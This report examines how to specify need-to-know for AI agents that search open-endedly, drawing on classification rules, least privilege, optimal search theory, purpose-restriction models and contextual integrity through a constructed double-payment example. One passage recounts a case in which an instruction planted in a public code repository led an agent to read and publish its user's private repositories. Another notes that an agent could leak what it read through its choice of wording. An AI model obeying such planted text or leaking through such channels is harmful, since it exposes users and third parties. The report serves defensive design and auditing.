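# Specifying need-to-know for AI agents that search without a fixed list of sources

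## What is need-to-know, and why is it hard to state for an agent that searches?

Need-to-know is the rule that a person may have a piece of information only if a legitimate task of theirs requires it. Governments apply the rule to secrets, and many companies apply some version of it to payroll files or customer records. Organisations now want to apply it to AI agents. An agent here is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and calling tools, such as search, file reading and email.

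Need-to-know is hard to state for an agent that searches because the agent often cannot say beforehand which files, messages or records it must read. In February 2026, four staff members of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry how anyone can hold an agent to the access it needs when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). In its *Statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training*, dated 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads the supervision of several global technology companies in the EU, said it had been in contact with a number of them in recent weeks about agents and related tools.

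### Need-to-know and least privilege

The official American definition of need-to-know is in Executive Order 13526, the rules on classified information that the White House issued in December 2009. The order defines need-to-know as a determination that a prospective recipient requires access to "specific classified information" to carry out, or help with, a lawful and authorised function of government. Someone therefore has to decide whether a particular recipient needs particular information before the recipient gets it. The order sets three conditions for access: an official has found the person eligible, the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a need-to-know. An analyst with a security clearance still may not open a file that none of her tasks requires.

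NIST's glossary of security terms includes a second definition of *need-to-know* besides the order's, in which an authorised holder of the information decides whether someone needs it. This has the advantage that the holder can know what is in the file and compare it with the task.

The order also defines access as the "ability or opportunity to gain knowledge" of classified information, so a person with the key to a cabinet has access to its contents whether or not she opens it. Likewise, an agent with the password to a mailbox has access to every message in it. Agencies may waive the need-to-know condition for people engaged in historical research if a senior official determines in writing that access is consistent with national security and takes steps to protect the information. The order gives no reason for the waiver, but a historian in an archive, much like a searching agent, cannot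 name the documents she needs until she has read some of the others.

The related rule in computer security is least privilege, one of eight design principles for protecting stored information in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is that this limits damage, because a program with few privileges can do little harm when it goes wrong. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine if somebody misuses a privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder give the military's need-to-know rule as an example of the principle.

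Need-to-know is closely related to least privilege, but it concerns information rather than permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading a mailbox. That single permission may give an agent access to ten thousand messages when the task requires only one. An administrator who lets the agent read the mailbox but not send or delete messages has done a good deal to enforce least privilege, but has not specified which messages the agent needs to see.

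Withdrawing a permission does not remove what a reader has already learned. In the scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent that has had access to sensitive data therefore counts as exposed to it for the rest of the session, even after the access lapses. The operator can clear this status only by discarding the agent's context, which is the text the model works from.

### How an agent works through a task

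*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes the basic pattern as a loop. The model reasons about the goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome, and repeats until the task is done. In a typical round, the model starts with an instruction and a description of the available tools, then produces a plan and a tool call, such as a search for a supplier's name. Ordinary software outside the model runs the call and adds the result to the context. The model then uses everything in the context to produce a new plan and a new call. Access controls apply when the software is about to run a call, because the system can still refuse it.

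In the loop, what the agent finds in one item informs its choice of the next. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes a method called "just in time" retrieval, in which the agent keeps references to material, such as file paths, stored queries and web links, and opens an item when the work calls for it, instead of loading everything relevant at the start. File names hint at what a file is for, and dates hint at whether it is still relevant.

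A payroll program reads the same fields every month, and the programmer who wrote it can list them, but an agent starts from a request in ordinary language. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) lists two consequences among the remaining obstacles to limiting what agents read. It is unclear what data a task described in ordinary language requires, and somebody has to set minimal privileges before the exact requirements are known. In this report, "open-ended search" means such a task, in which what the agent must read next depends on what it has read so far.

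Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated part of this problem. Under the heading "dynamics of use", they warned that protection systems become much more complex once running programs can request changes to their own access, and they judged provisions for such changes at least as important as the rules fixed at the start. Even fixed rules have proved hard to limit to the access a program needs. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the software platform GitHub, showing that 99.8% had more privileges than they needed.

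### The double payment

This report uses a constructed example throughout. A finance manager at a company in the European Union notices that the company paid a supplier twice in March, and asks an agent why. The agent can reach a payment log, a folder that the finance team shares, and the mailbox of a clerk who deals with the supplier. The explanation may be in any of the three. One email in the mailbox mentions the clerk's sick leave.

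If the log shows the same invoice number twice, somebody probably entered one invoice twice, and the search can more or less stop there. If it shows two different invoice numbers for the same amount, the agent has to see the invoices, which should be in the shared folder. If the later invoice has a note about a correction "as agreed by email", the agent also has to search the mailbox. When the manager types the question, neither she nor the agent can tell which case applies.

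The clerk holds the messages and could perhaps tell, but may have forgotten, be away, or have made the mistake the manager is asking about. NIST's second definition relies on the holder's judgement, which may not be available here.

The email about sick leave causes a separate difficulty because it contains health information, and the manager's question does not concern anyone's health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, treats health information as special category data and protects it more strictly than other personal data. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, that agents may draw on special category data "in unexpected ways in the pursuit of open-ended goals". Yet nobody can be sure that the email is irrelevant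 until somebody opens it, because a colleague standing in for the clerk may have paid the invoice again.

### Reading, using and passing on

An agent can do three things with the clerk's email, and a rule about one of them leaves the other two open.

- Reading: the content of the email enters the agent's context.
- Using: the content affects what the agent does next or what it concludes.
- Passing on: the content leaves the agent, for example in its answer to the manager, in a message to somebody else, or in a request to an outside service.

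Under European law, reading personal data counts as processing it, even if nothing is passed on. Article 4(2) of the GDPR defines processing as any operation on personal data, "whether or not by automated means", and lists retrieval, consultation, use and disclosure by transmission as separate examples. If the agent opens the email about the clerk's sick leave, finds it irrelevant and leaves it out of the answer, the company has still processed data about the clerk's health. The reading can be lawful, but the company needs a legal basis for it and has to respect the principles of the GDPR.

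The definition covers only personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable living person. The European Commission's *What constitutes personal data processing?* gives a company registration number as an example of data that is not personal. Parts of the payment log may therefore raise no question under the GDPR, but an entry with the clerk's name beside it does raise one.

Checking only the final answer is also inadequate for a technical reason. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that when a model only answered questions, a filter on the output could protect privacy at a single place. An agent exposes information earlier, in the queries it writes, the records it retrieves, the details it passes to tools and the notes it keeps for later sessions. Using information is the hardest of the three acts to observe, because a language model generates each step from its whole context.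 Once the email is in that context, it can affect later steps without leaving a visible trace.

Saltzer and Schroeder treated limits on passing information on as a distinct kind of protection, which they called "putting strings on information". Their example was a tax adviser, who has to see a client's income information but should not be able to give it to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 they found that few computer systems enforced such limits and that the mechanisms for doing so were incomplete.

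### Too short and too long

People usually apply least privilege by listing what the agent may open. In the double-payment case, a short list might contain the log and the folder. If the explanation is in the mailbox, the agent fails or, worse, reports the most plausible account it can construct from the log and the folder. Companies that the ICO consulted said more generally that agents without enough data and tools can do far less.

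A long list contains all three places, so the task will probably succeed. But the mailbox also holds the clerk's messages about every other supplier and about the clerk's own life, along with other people's replies. None of these people gave the agent a task, and most will never learn that it read their words. The ICO calls this "invisible processing" and warns that it can keep people from exercising their rights over their information. A long list also increases the harm an attacker can do by tampering with the agent. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which a malicious instruction, planted in a public code repository, led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent's credentials gave it access to all of the user's private repositories, regardless of its current task.

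The ICO says that organisations must not give an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future", and that an organisation which has defined its purpose can establish the type and volume of information it needs. This is true for the payroll program, but the finance manager has a clear purpose and still cannot say whether it requires the mailbox.

### What a usable specification must do

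Three existing frameworks might supply the missing rule. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that privacy means information flowing in line with the norms of its social setting. The other two are GDPR rules. Purpose limitation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires that personal data be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose, and European courts have developed case law on what "necessary" means.

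To be of use to the finance manager, a specification of need-to-know has to pass four tests:

- It decides each reading before it happens. Reading is already processing, and nobody can undo it afterwards.
- It is checkable. Someone other than the agent can establish, from the rule and a record of the search, whether the rule allowed a given reading.
- It lets the task succeed. A flat ban on mailboxes is easy to apply and easy to check, and it leaves the manager without an answer whenever the answer is in an email.
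- It protects third parties, such as the clerk and the people who wrote to the clerk, who have no part in the search and no chance to object while it runs.

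## Can the information a search needs be defined before the search is run?

A company can often define beforehand how its agent should choose what to open next, but it can rarely list the items the agent will need to open. An item is necessary in hindsight if it contained what the task required, and necessary at the time of the decision if reading it was reasonable given what the agent knew then. In the double-payment case, the agent may have good reason to open the payment log and still find nothing useful there.

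### One message among 600

Suppose the clerk's mailbox holds 600 messages in no particular order, and one of them explains the double payment, but the agent must open a message to know whether it is the right one. In hindsight, the task required one message. But the agent is equally likely to reach that message at any position from first to 600th, so it opens (600 + 1) / 2 = 300.5 messages on average. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) derives this formula for a target in one of n boxes. No order of opening does better when every box is equally likely to hold the target. If none of the messages explains the payment, the agent must open all 600 to find that out.

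Computer scientists study this gap in decision tree theory by counting how many pieces of an input a procedure must examine to answer a question about the whole. Buhrman and de Wolf (2002) survey several such counts in *Complexity Measures and Decision Tree Complexity*. Query complexity is the number of pieces the best procedure examines on its worst input, when it can use the pieces it has already seen to choose the next one. Certificate complexity is the number of pieces that suffice to prove the answer when the prover already knows which ones to show.

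An agent may need to find out whether any of n messages explains the payment. One message that does is enough to prove a yes, but the agent can only prove a no by reading all n. *Decision Trees* (Arora and Barak, 2006) shows that every procedure must examine all n in the worst case, because an adversary can answer "no" to the first n − 1 queries and leave the answer open until the last. An auditor who finds that an agent opened 400 messages and used one therefore cannot conclude that the agent was careless. The one message is the certificate, the evidence that proves the answer, and its size is a poor guide to how much the agent had to read to find it.

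The gap remains even when short proofs exist for both yes and no answers. Arora and Barak's example is a question made of alternating layers of "all of these" and "any of these". With ten layers and 1,024 inputs, 32 inputs are always enough to prove the answer, but every procedure must examine all 1,024 in at least one case. They also prove that query complexity is never more than the square of certificate complexity. This example reaches that limit, since 32 squared is 1,024.

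References can make a search much shorter. In the "address function" that Buhrman and de Wolf describe, the first k bits of the input give the position of one of the 2^k bits that follow, and the answer is the bit at that position. With k = 9, the input has 521 bits. A procedure that reads the address first needs only ten of them, but a list drawn up before anyone has seen the address must contain all 521 to work for every input. Company records often refer to one another in this way, as when a payment log leads to an invoice and the invoice to an email. An administrator who has to list the agent's files beforehand must therefore allow every file that a reference might point to.

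### The double payment in numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. Exactly one of the three sources contains the explanation, and the agent recognises it when it opens that source.

| Source | Probability that it holds the explanation | Privacy cost of opening it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment log | 0.3 | 1 |
| Shared folder | 0.4 | 4 |
| Clerk's mailbox | 0.3 | 15 |

The privacy penalty represents the intrusion on everyone whose information is in the source. Finding the explanation is worth 40 in the same units.

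If the agent could open only the mailbox, it should not do so, because the expected gain is 0.3 × 40 − 15 = −3. But if it has already opened the log and the folder without finding the explanation, the explanation must be in the mailbox, and opening it gains 40 − 15 = 25. The gain changes because the agent has ruled out the other two sources, even though the mailbox and the manager's question are the same as before.

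| Procedure | Expected privacy cost | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open only the right source (possible only in hindsight) | 6.4 | 100% |
| Log, folder, mailbox, stopping when the explanation turns up | 8.3 | 100% |
| Folder, mailbox, log, stopping when the explanation turns up | 13.3 | 100% |
| Open all three regardless | 20 | 100% |
| Log, then folder if needed, never the mailbox | 3.8 | 70% |

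The 8.3 is a probability-weighted average of three cases. With probability 0.3, the agent finds the explanation in the log and the total is 1. With probability 0.4 the total is 1 + 4 = 5, and with probability 0.3 it is 1 + 4 + 15 = 20. For someone who knew the right source, the average would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.4. The difference of 1.9 comes from not knowing the right source, and no access rule can remove it without better information about where to look.

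A fixed list of log and folder does the least privacy harm, but the manager gets no answer 30% of the time. Subtracting the privacy harm from the expected value of an answer gives 0.7 × 40 − 3.8 = 24.2 for the list and 40 − 8.3 = 31.7 for the full sequence. The full sequence also protects the clerk fairly well, because the agent opens the mailbox in only 30% of cases, compared with 60% if it starts with the folder and then goes to the mailbox.

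The calculation assumes that one of the three sources holds the explanation. If the bank made the mistake, the agent could open all three and find nothing. Opening the mailbox last is worthwhile if the chance that it holds the explanation at that point is above 15 / 40, or 37.5%. If the three probabilities keep their proportions, the chance stays above this threshold as long as the chance that none of the sources holds the explanation is below one in three.

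### Which source to open first

The rule is to open sources in descending order of probability divided by cost. This ratio is 0.3 for the log, 0.1 for the folder and 0.02 for the mailbox, so the log comes first and the mailbox last. Lidbetter traces the rule to a 1957 exercise by the mathematician Richard Bellman and notes that it is equivalent to a 1956 rule for scheduling jobs.

Swapping two sources that are next to each other in the order shows why the rule works. Opening the folder before the mailbox avoids the mailbox's cost whenever the explanation is in the folder, which saves 0.4 × 15 = 6 on average. The opposite order avoids the folder's cost whenever the explanation is in the mailbox, which saves only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average, so the folder should come first. The order stays the same as the search continues, because each failure raises the probabilities of the remaining sources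 by the same factor.

The economist Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) solves a more general problem. A searcher faces closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward and a fee for opening it, and keeps the best reward she has found when she stops. Each box has a "reservation price", the sure reward that would make her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She opens the box with the highest reservation price next, and stops when her best reward so far exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. Suppose each box has a fee c and a probability p of containing an object worth R, and is otherwise empty. If the boxes are worth opening at all, each one's reservation price is R − c/p, so she again starts with the box that has the highest ratio of probability to fee.

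Weitzman assumes that the boxes are independent, so opening one tells the searcher nothing about what is in another. If the three sources were independent, their reservation prices would be about 36.7 for the log, 30 for the folder and −3 for the mailbox. Stopping is worth zero, so the agent would never open the mailbox, even after failing to find the explanation in the log and the folder. A fixed list should therefore exclude the mailbox if the sources are independent, but not if the explanation must be in one of them.

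A cap on the number of sources an agent may open also changes which one it should open first. If it may open only one, the folder is the best choice, with an expected gain of 0.4 × 40 − 4 = 12, against 0.3 × 40 − 1 = 11 for the log. If it may open all three, it should start with the log. Weitzman found the same effect with two research projects, one worth 55.5 alone and the other 19.7. A company that could pursue both did slightly better by starting with the second (56.3 against 55.9), because its small chance of a very large reward could end the search early.

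### When one source points to another

In practice the agent learns more from a source than whether it contains the explanation. Suppose the log always shows where to look next. The agent opens the log at a cost of 1 and then goes straight to the right place, so the expected cost falls from 8.3 to 1 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.3 × 15 = 7.1. It sometimes opens the mailbox without first opening the folder. An administrator who had fixed the order in advance would have forbidden this.

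*Approximating Pandora's Box with Correlations*, a 2021 paper, describes how a searcher opening boxes with related contents must balance finding a good box quickly against learning about the boxes she has not opened. So it can be right to open a source that is unlikely to contain the explanation. The log would be worth reading even if it never contained the explanation, as long as it reliably showed where to look. Under a test that counts only items containing the answer, reading the log would be classed as unnecessary.

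*Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (Bansal, Huang and Zhu, 2025) distinguishes search procedures by how far they adapt. A non-adaptive procedure opens a fixed set of boxes, much like an access list. A partially adaptive procedure opens boxes in a fixed order and decides after each one whether to stop. A fully adaptive procedure also uses what it has found to choose the next box, as an agent does when it reads "as agreed by email" in a note and then searches the email.

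Good fully adaptive procedures are hard to compute. For fixed orders, Bansal and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose expected cost is at most four times that of the best fixed order, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For fully adaptive search, it was not known when they wrote in October 2025 whether an efficient algorithm could guarantee any constant factor. They also note that adaptive procedures can be hard to learn from experience, because the first box may contain a code for the box to open next, and a procedure cannot learn an arbitrary code from past samples.

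These results matter little when there are only three sources, which a person can compare by hand, but they matter for an agent with access to thousands of files. A language model has one advantage: it can understand a clue like "as agreed by email" without having seen a similar case. But nobody can list all such clues beforehand. A company can still require the agent to record why it expects to find the explanation in the next source, and to consider less burdensome sources first.

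### What it means to read something for a purpose

The calculations require a probability and a cost for every source. The manager's purpose might seem enough to settle what the agent may read, without these numbers. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) gives purpose a mathematical definition, separate from its legal meaning, with the aim of automating audits of rules such as "staff may use medical records only for treatment". Earlier software relied on people to label actions with purposes by intuition. Tschantz and colleagues propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose.

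They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard description of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- a set of states that the world can be in
- a set of actions
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state
- a reward for each action in each state, which here measures how well the action serves the purpose
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

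A plan assigns an action to every state, and an optimal plan has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. If no optimal plan for treatment includes sending a record to a colleague, the auditor concludes that the doctor did not send it for treatment.

Tschantz and colleagues require an action to be non-redundant rather than strictly necessary. An action is non-redundant if the sequence of actions would no longer achieve the goal with that action removed and everything else unchanged. They consider a physician who must send a record to one of two specialists to reach a diagnosis. Sending it to either specialist is not strictly necessary, because the other would do, yet the physician has to choose one, and the transmission will be for diagnosis. In the double-payment case, the clerk and a supervisor may both have a copy of the same email. Strict necessity would rule out opening either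 mailbox, while non-redundancy allows the agent to open one but not both. It does not require the agent to choose the less intrusive one.

A plan can also fail through bad luck. The published version, *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), describes a physician who can diagnose a patient from an X-ray with probability 0.9. If he can't, he sends the X-ray to his own private practice, where a test produces a diagnosis with probability 0.8. Even if that test fails, sending the X-ray still counts as being for treatment, because it was the best plan at the time. If he sends the X-ray after already finding the problem in it, he only delays the diagnosis, and the audit finds a violation.

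Most people seem to judge such cases the same way. Tschantz and colleagues asked 187 online participants about a hospital that allowed its staff to share records with a specialist only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The researchers acknowledge that the descriptions mentioned the plan explicitly, which may have led participants to think about planning. Still, the answers support judging a reading by what the agent could expect from it. An agent that opens the log and finds nothing may still have read it for the manager's purpose.

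The same method can produce a rule in advance. Tschantz and colleagues simulated a physician with access to a regional database of medical records, who could either read a patient's record in case that patient came for treatment or study general medical literature. When a given patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming next, reading the record was justified only if it improved that patient's treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying would. They suggest that managers could turn this into an instruction not to read a patient's record without a reason to think that this patient is much more likely than average to seek care. The physician can apply this instruction before opening any record, and nobody has to list the permitted records.

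### What an agent knows, and what it uses

A Markov decision process assumes that the planner always knows the current state, but a searching agent does not know where the explanation is, which is part of the state. Tschantz, Datta and Wing's 2013 paper, *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, therefore uses a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner assigns a probability to each possible state and updates it after every observation. In the double payment example, the agent starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 for the three places the explanation could be. If it opens the log and does not find the explanation, these become 0, 4/7 and 3/7. A reading is then necessary if it is part of the best plan given the agent's probabilities when it decides to read.

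Tschantz and colleagues mainly study the use of information that someone has already received. In their example, an advertising network looks up a visitor in a database but has promised not to use the visitor's gender for marketing. One advertisement is worth 9 when the visitor is a woman and 3 when the visitor is a man, another is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and a third is worth 7 either way. If women and men are equally common, a network that does not know the gender should show the third, since the other two are worth only 6 on average. Under their rule, the network must plan as if it could not tell apart any two observations that differ only in gender. An auditor can compare the network's actual behaviour with the behaviour this planning would produce.

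In the clerk's mailbox, the agent would have to treat messages that differed only in health information as the same. This works when the sick leave is irrelevant. But if a colleague paid the invoice again while standing in for the clerk, the clerk's absence is part of the explanation for the second payment, and the agent could not use the reason for that absence.

Judging behaviour alone also leaves a loophole. Suppose the network has two versions of the third advertisement, equally good for everyone, and shows one to women and the other to men. Each choice is consistent with an optimal plan made without knowing anyone's gender, although the network is using gender to decide. Similarly, an agent could reveal something it read by choosing between two equally good wordings of an answer. Tschantz and colleagues have a stricter definition that excludes this, but it depends on how the network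 chose its action, which the auditor usually cannot see.

### Why purpose alone does not protect the clerk

In these models, the reward measures only how well an action serves the purpose. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* distinguishes purpose restrictions from minimal disclosure, since an action can be for a purpose even if it uses more information than necessary.

In the double-payment example, suppose each source takes the same time to open. A plan that aims only to find the explanation soon starts with the folder, which is the most likely place. It can then open the log and the mailbox in either order, because each had a probability of 0.3. The average privacy loss is 9.1 if the log comes second and 13.3 if the mailbox does, but an auditor who considers only speed would accept both orders. The auditor would reject the order with the lowest privacy loss, because it starts with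 the log and so delays the expected discovery. To prefer that order, the auditor has to include privacy loss in the reward.

But then the agent has more than one aim, which Tschantz and colleagues found difficult to model. In their example, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture at a conference in Washington. He would rather drive to either city, but has time for both only if he flies. He would not have taken either flight without the lecture, or without the meeting, so by that test each flight is for both purposes. The conference would then seem to owe him the cost of the New York flight as well. Tschantz and colleagues suggest instead that he flew to Washington for the conference, under the constraint that he must not miss the meeting.

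The same problem can arise with an agent. Suppose only the mailbox is available, and the manager also wants to know how promptly the clerk answers suppliers, which is worth 5 to her. The explanation has an expected value of 12, so neither aim alone justifies opening the mailbox at a cost of 15. Together they are worth 17, so the agent would open it. A company can prevent this by requiring one stated task to justify each reading, and by treating privacy as a constraint on that task. It must then decide how strict the constraint should be.

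An action may also fit both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. The physician who sends an X-ray to his own practice earns money from it, and if sending it there was also the best way to reach a diagnosis, no one can tell from the record which reason moved him. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that some organisations should prohibit such conflicts of interest outright. A manager who already suspects the clerk of something else could similarly use a question about a payment to pursue that suspicion.

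### Who supplies the probabilities

An auditor needs to know what the agent did and what else it could have done, which requires a model of the agent's surroundings. Tschantz and colleagues call building such a model difficult. Even their simulated physician, who could remember only two or three past actions, required models with 1,088 and 16,250 states.

The agent itself could provide the model. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* suggests that an auditor might compel the person under audit to hand over the model they used, then check that their actions fit it. This would show that the actions are consistent with the model, but someone who invents the probabilities afterwards can justify almost any search. The agent should therefore record its estimates before it opens each source. It is less clear whether those estimates will be any good. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that even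 small language models could weigh uncertainty against cost in a simple search for one prize among several boxes, but that models struggled to reason about costs unaided in two more realistic tasks.

The order does not depend on precise estimates. With the costs in the example, opening the mailbox first is best only if the probability that it holds the explanation is at least 75%, and the example assumes 30%. Once the log has failed, the mailbox should come before the folder only if its probability is at least 15/19, or about 79%. If an agent opens the mailbox early, a reviewer can ask what it had seen that made the mailbox so much more likely, without deciding whether 30% was the right estimate. A note on the invoice that refers to an email would be a good answer.

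The probabilities may also depend on the rule itself, because somebody who paid the supplier twice on purpose may have kept the evidence where the agent is least likely to look. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (2017) covers the case of an opponent who hides an object to make the search as costly as possible. The opponent's best strategy is to choose each place with a probability proportional to the cost of searching it, which here means choosing the mailbox 75% of the time. The expected cost of the search is then 16.05, whatever order the agent searches in. Such a person can keep the agent from finding the evidence if the agent has a fixed list that excludes the mailbox, but can only make the search more intrusive if the agent follows a sequence that ends in the mailbox.

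### Who sets the costs

The company sets the cost of opening the mailbox, though most of that cost falls on the clerk and the people who wrote to the clerk. The search order again depends little on the exact figure, since the mailbox comes last at any cost above 3. The figure matters much more to whether the agent opens the mailbox at all. After the log and the folder have failed, the agent opens it at a cost of 39 but not at 41. The manager can also justify reading mail in cases the clerk would consider outrageous by raising the value of an answer from 40 to 100. There is no mathematical basis for choosing between the manager's figure and the clerk's.

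The cost also depends on how much the agent opens at once. If it can search the mailbox for the supplier's name and read only the results, the cost might fall from 15 to 2. The ratio would rise to 0.15, so this narrow search should come before the folder. But the clerk may have written "the March invoice" without naming the supplier. Lidbetter accounts for such misses by multiplying the probability that the target is in a place by the probability that a search there would find it. If the narrow search finds the right message only half the time, its ratio falls to 0.075 and the folder comes first again. The company would also have to decide whether a failed search for the name justifies opening the rest of the mailbox, at a cost that other people will bear.

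## Does contextual integrity say what an agent may read?

Contextual integrity gives fairly clear guidance on what an agent may tell the finance manager, but much weaker guidance on what it may read to find out. Kochar and colleagues call the theory a natural fit for limiting the data that agents collect and share, because whether it permits a flow of information depends on the circumstances. One of those circumstances is the type of information, but an agent usually has to open an email to learn what type it contains.

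### The five parts of a flow

The theory began as a response to surveillance in public places. People objected to closed-circuit television and shopper cards, although what these recorded was hardly secret, and older theories of privacy had trouble explaining why. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed that gathering information and spreading it must both fit the norms of the setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters:

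- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as "with consent", "in confidence" or "with a warrant".

When a patient tells a doctor about an illness in confidence, the flow of information fits the norms of healthcare. If the doctor sells the same information to an advertiser, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle change, and the flow breaks those norms. A description of a flow that leaves out any of these five elements is ambiguous. The description identifies people by their roles, because it matters that the recipient is a doctor.

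Norms come from custom, law, religion, ethics, practical necessity and fashion, and many are unwritten. They belong to social contexts such as healthcare, education or the workplace, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. For example, Zimmer (2005) writes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that it is appropriate for patients to share details of their physical condition in a medical context, but not their salary.

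New technology often breaks existing norms, and Nissenbaum does not treat every breach as wrong. She favours the existing norm by default, because it usually represents a settled compromise between different interests. She then compares it with the new practice, asking who gains and who loses from the change, how it affects values such as fairness and freedom, and whether it serves the purposes of the context. For example, patients who fear that their information will spread may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning can count against a patient's wishes, as when doctors report infectious diseases to health officials.

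### A norm as a formula

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006) turned part of the theory into formal logic so that computers could check flows against norms. Positive norms describe allowed flows, and negative norms describe prohibited ones. The later *Understanding and Protecting Privacy* (Datta, Blocki and colleagues) counts a flow as compliant if it satisfies at least one of the positive norms that apply to it and all of the negative ones.

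One of their examples is a simplified rule for hospitals. A hospital may send a person's health information to another party only if the recipient is that person's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the person has already consented. In their notation, slightly tidied:

```
for all p1, p2, m, q, t, τ:
  send(p1, p2, m, τ) and tagged(m, q, t)
  implies
     not attr_in(t, phi)
  or (inrole(p2, doctorOf(q), τ) and purp(m, treatment))
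  or (for some τ' < τ: consents(q, sendaction(p1, p2, (q, t)), τ'))
```

The first half describes a flow in which p1 sends p2 a message m at time τ, and m carries information of type t about person q. At least one of three conditions must then hold: t is not protected health information ("phi"), p2 is q's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or q consented at some earlier time τ'. This becomes a rule for the clerk's company if we replace the doctor with "personnel officer" and treatment with "managing the absence".

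A computer can check most of these conditions against logs and staff records, but only a person can judge the purpose of a message. Datta and colleagues therefore allow a condition to be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm checks what it can and returns the remaining conditions for someone to settle. It can also run before an action, so an agent could receive a list of unsettled conditions before it sends an answer.

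### The email about the clerk's sick leave

Suppose the clerk wrote the email to a colleague who was about to stand in. It gives the diagnosis and the dates of the absence, and asks the colleague to deal with the supplier's open invoices. The colleague then paid an invoice that the clerk had already paid. The email and its later uses make up three flows:

| | Clerk writes to colleague | Agent opens the email | Agent answers the manager |
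| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk and colleague |
| Sender | Clerk | Company's mail system | Agent |
| Recipient | Colleague | Agent working for the manager | Finance manager |
| Type | Diagnosis, dates, open invoices | The same | Two people processed one invoice |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, to hand over work | On the manager's instruction, without the clerk's knowledge | To explain a payment |

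Telling the manager who processed the payment is appropriate, because a finance manager's role includes knowing this. Passing on the diagnosis would be inappropriate, because the clerk gave it to a colleague in confidence and a finance manager does not need to know employees' illnesses to supervise payments. It would also harm the workplace, since employees who expect managers to see such messages will write less helpful ones when handing over work.

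Simpler rules do worse here. A rule against passing on health data might also remove the dates of the absence, which the manager may need to find other invoices the colleague handled. A rule that permits anything relevant to the question might permit the diagnosis, because the illness led to the handover, which led to the second payment. Contextual integrity excludes the diagnosis even though it helps explain the payment.

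The wording of the answer also matters. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to draft messages that protected a user's private details, then had a simulated recipient ask two ordinary follow-up questions. After these questions, the share of details that an observer could guess exactly rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points when the models had used vague wording, 8.3 points when they had left the details out, and 3.9 points when they had replaced them with plausible inventions. However, a manager who is checking the accounts should not receive an invented explanation. Leaving the detail out is the better option here, because "two people processed the invoice" mostly answers the manager's question, whereas "the clerk was away for medical reasons" prompts another one.

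### Judging an email before opening it

The agent can fill in the table's middle column, the type of information, only after it has opened the email. Until then it may know the sender, the date and the subject line, but the subject line could be as uninformative as "next week".

Nissenbaum discusses a related gap between a signal and its meaning. A mouse click reaches a computer as an electrical pulse, and nobody has norms about pulses. Norms apply once someone interprets the click as, say, a search for information about syphilis. An unopened email already means a good deal to the clerk, but the agent has to decide whether to read it before knowing what it means.

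The formal version has the same problem. Datta and colleagues assume that senders tag every message with the types of information it carries, which people rarely do with ordinary email. Their rule applies only to tagged messages, so an untagged email satisfies it automatically, even if the email contains a diagnosis.

The theory can deal with part of this through the transmission principle. One of Nissenbaum's examples is the warrant that American police need for a search, which a judge grants if they show probable cause. The judge does not know exactly what the police will find. The type of information is roughly "whatever is in the house", and whether the search is acceptable depends on the conditions for the warrant.

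A company could write a similar norm for its agent. The norm might let the agent open messages between the clerk and the supplier from March if it cannot explain the payment from the log and the folder, provided that it first records why it expects to find the explanation in those messages. Every parameter of this norm has a value before the agent opens anything, although the type of information is only "correspondence with a supplier". But the theory does not determine how good the agent's reason must be, so the company has to get that standard from somewhere else.

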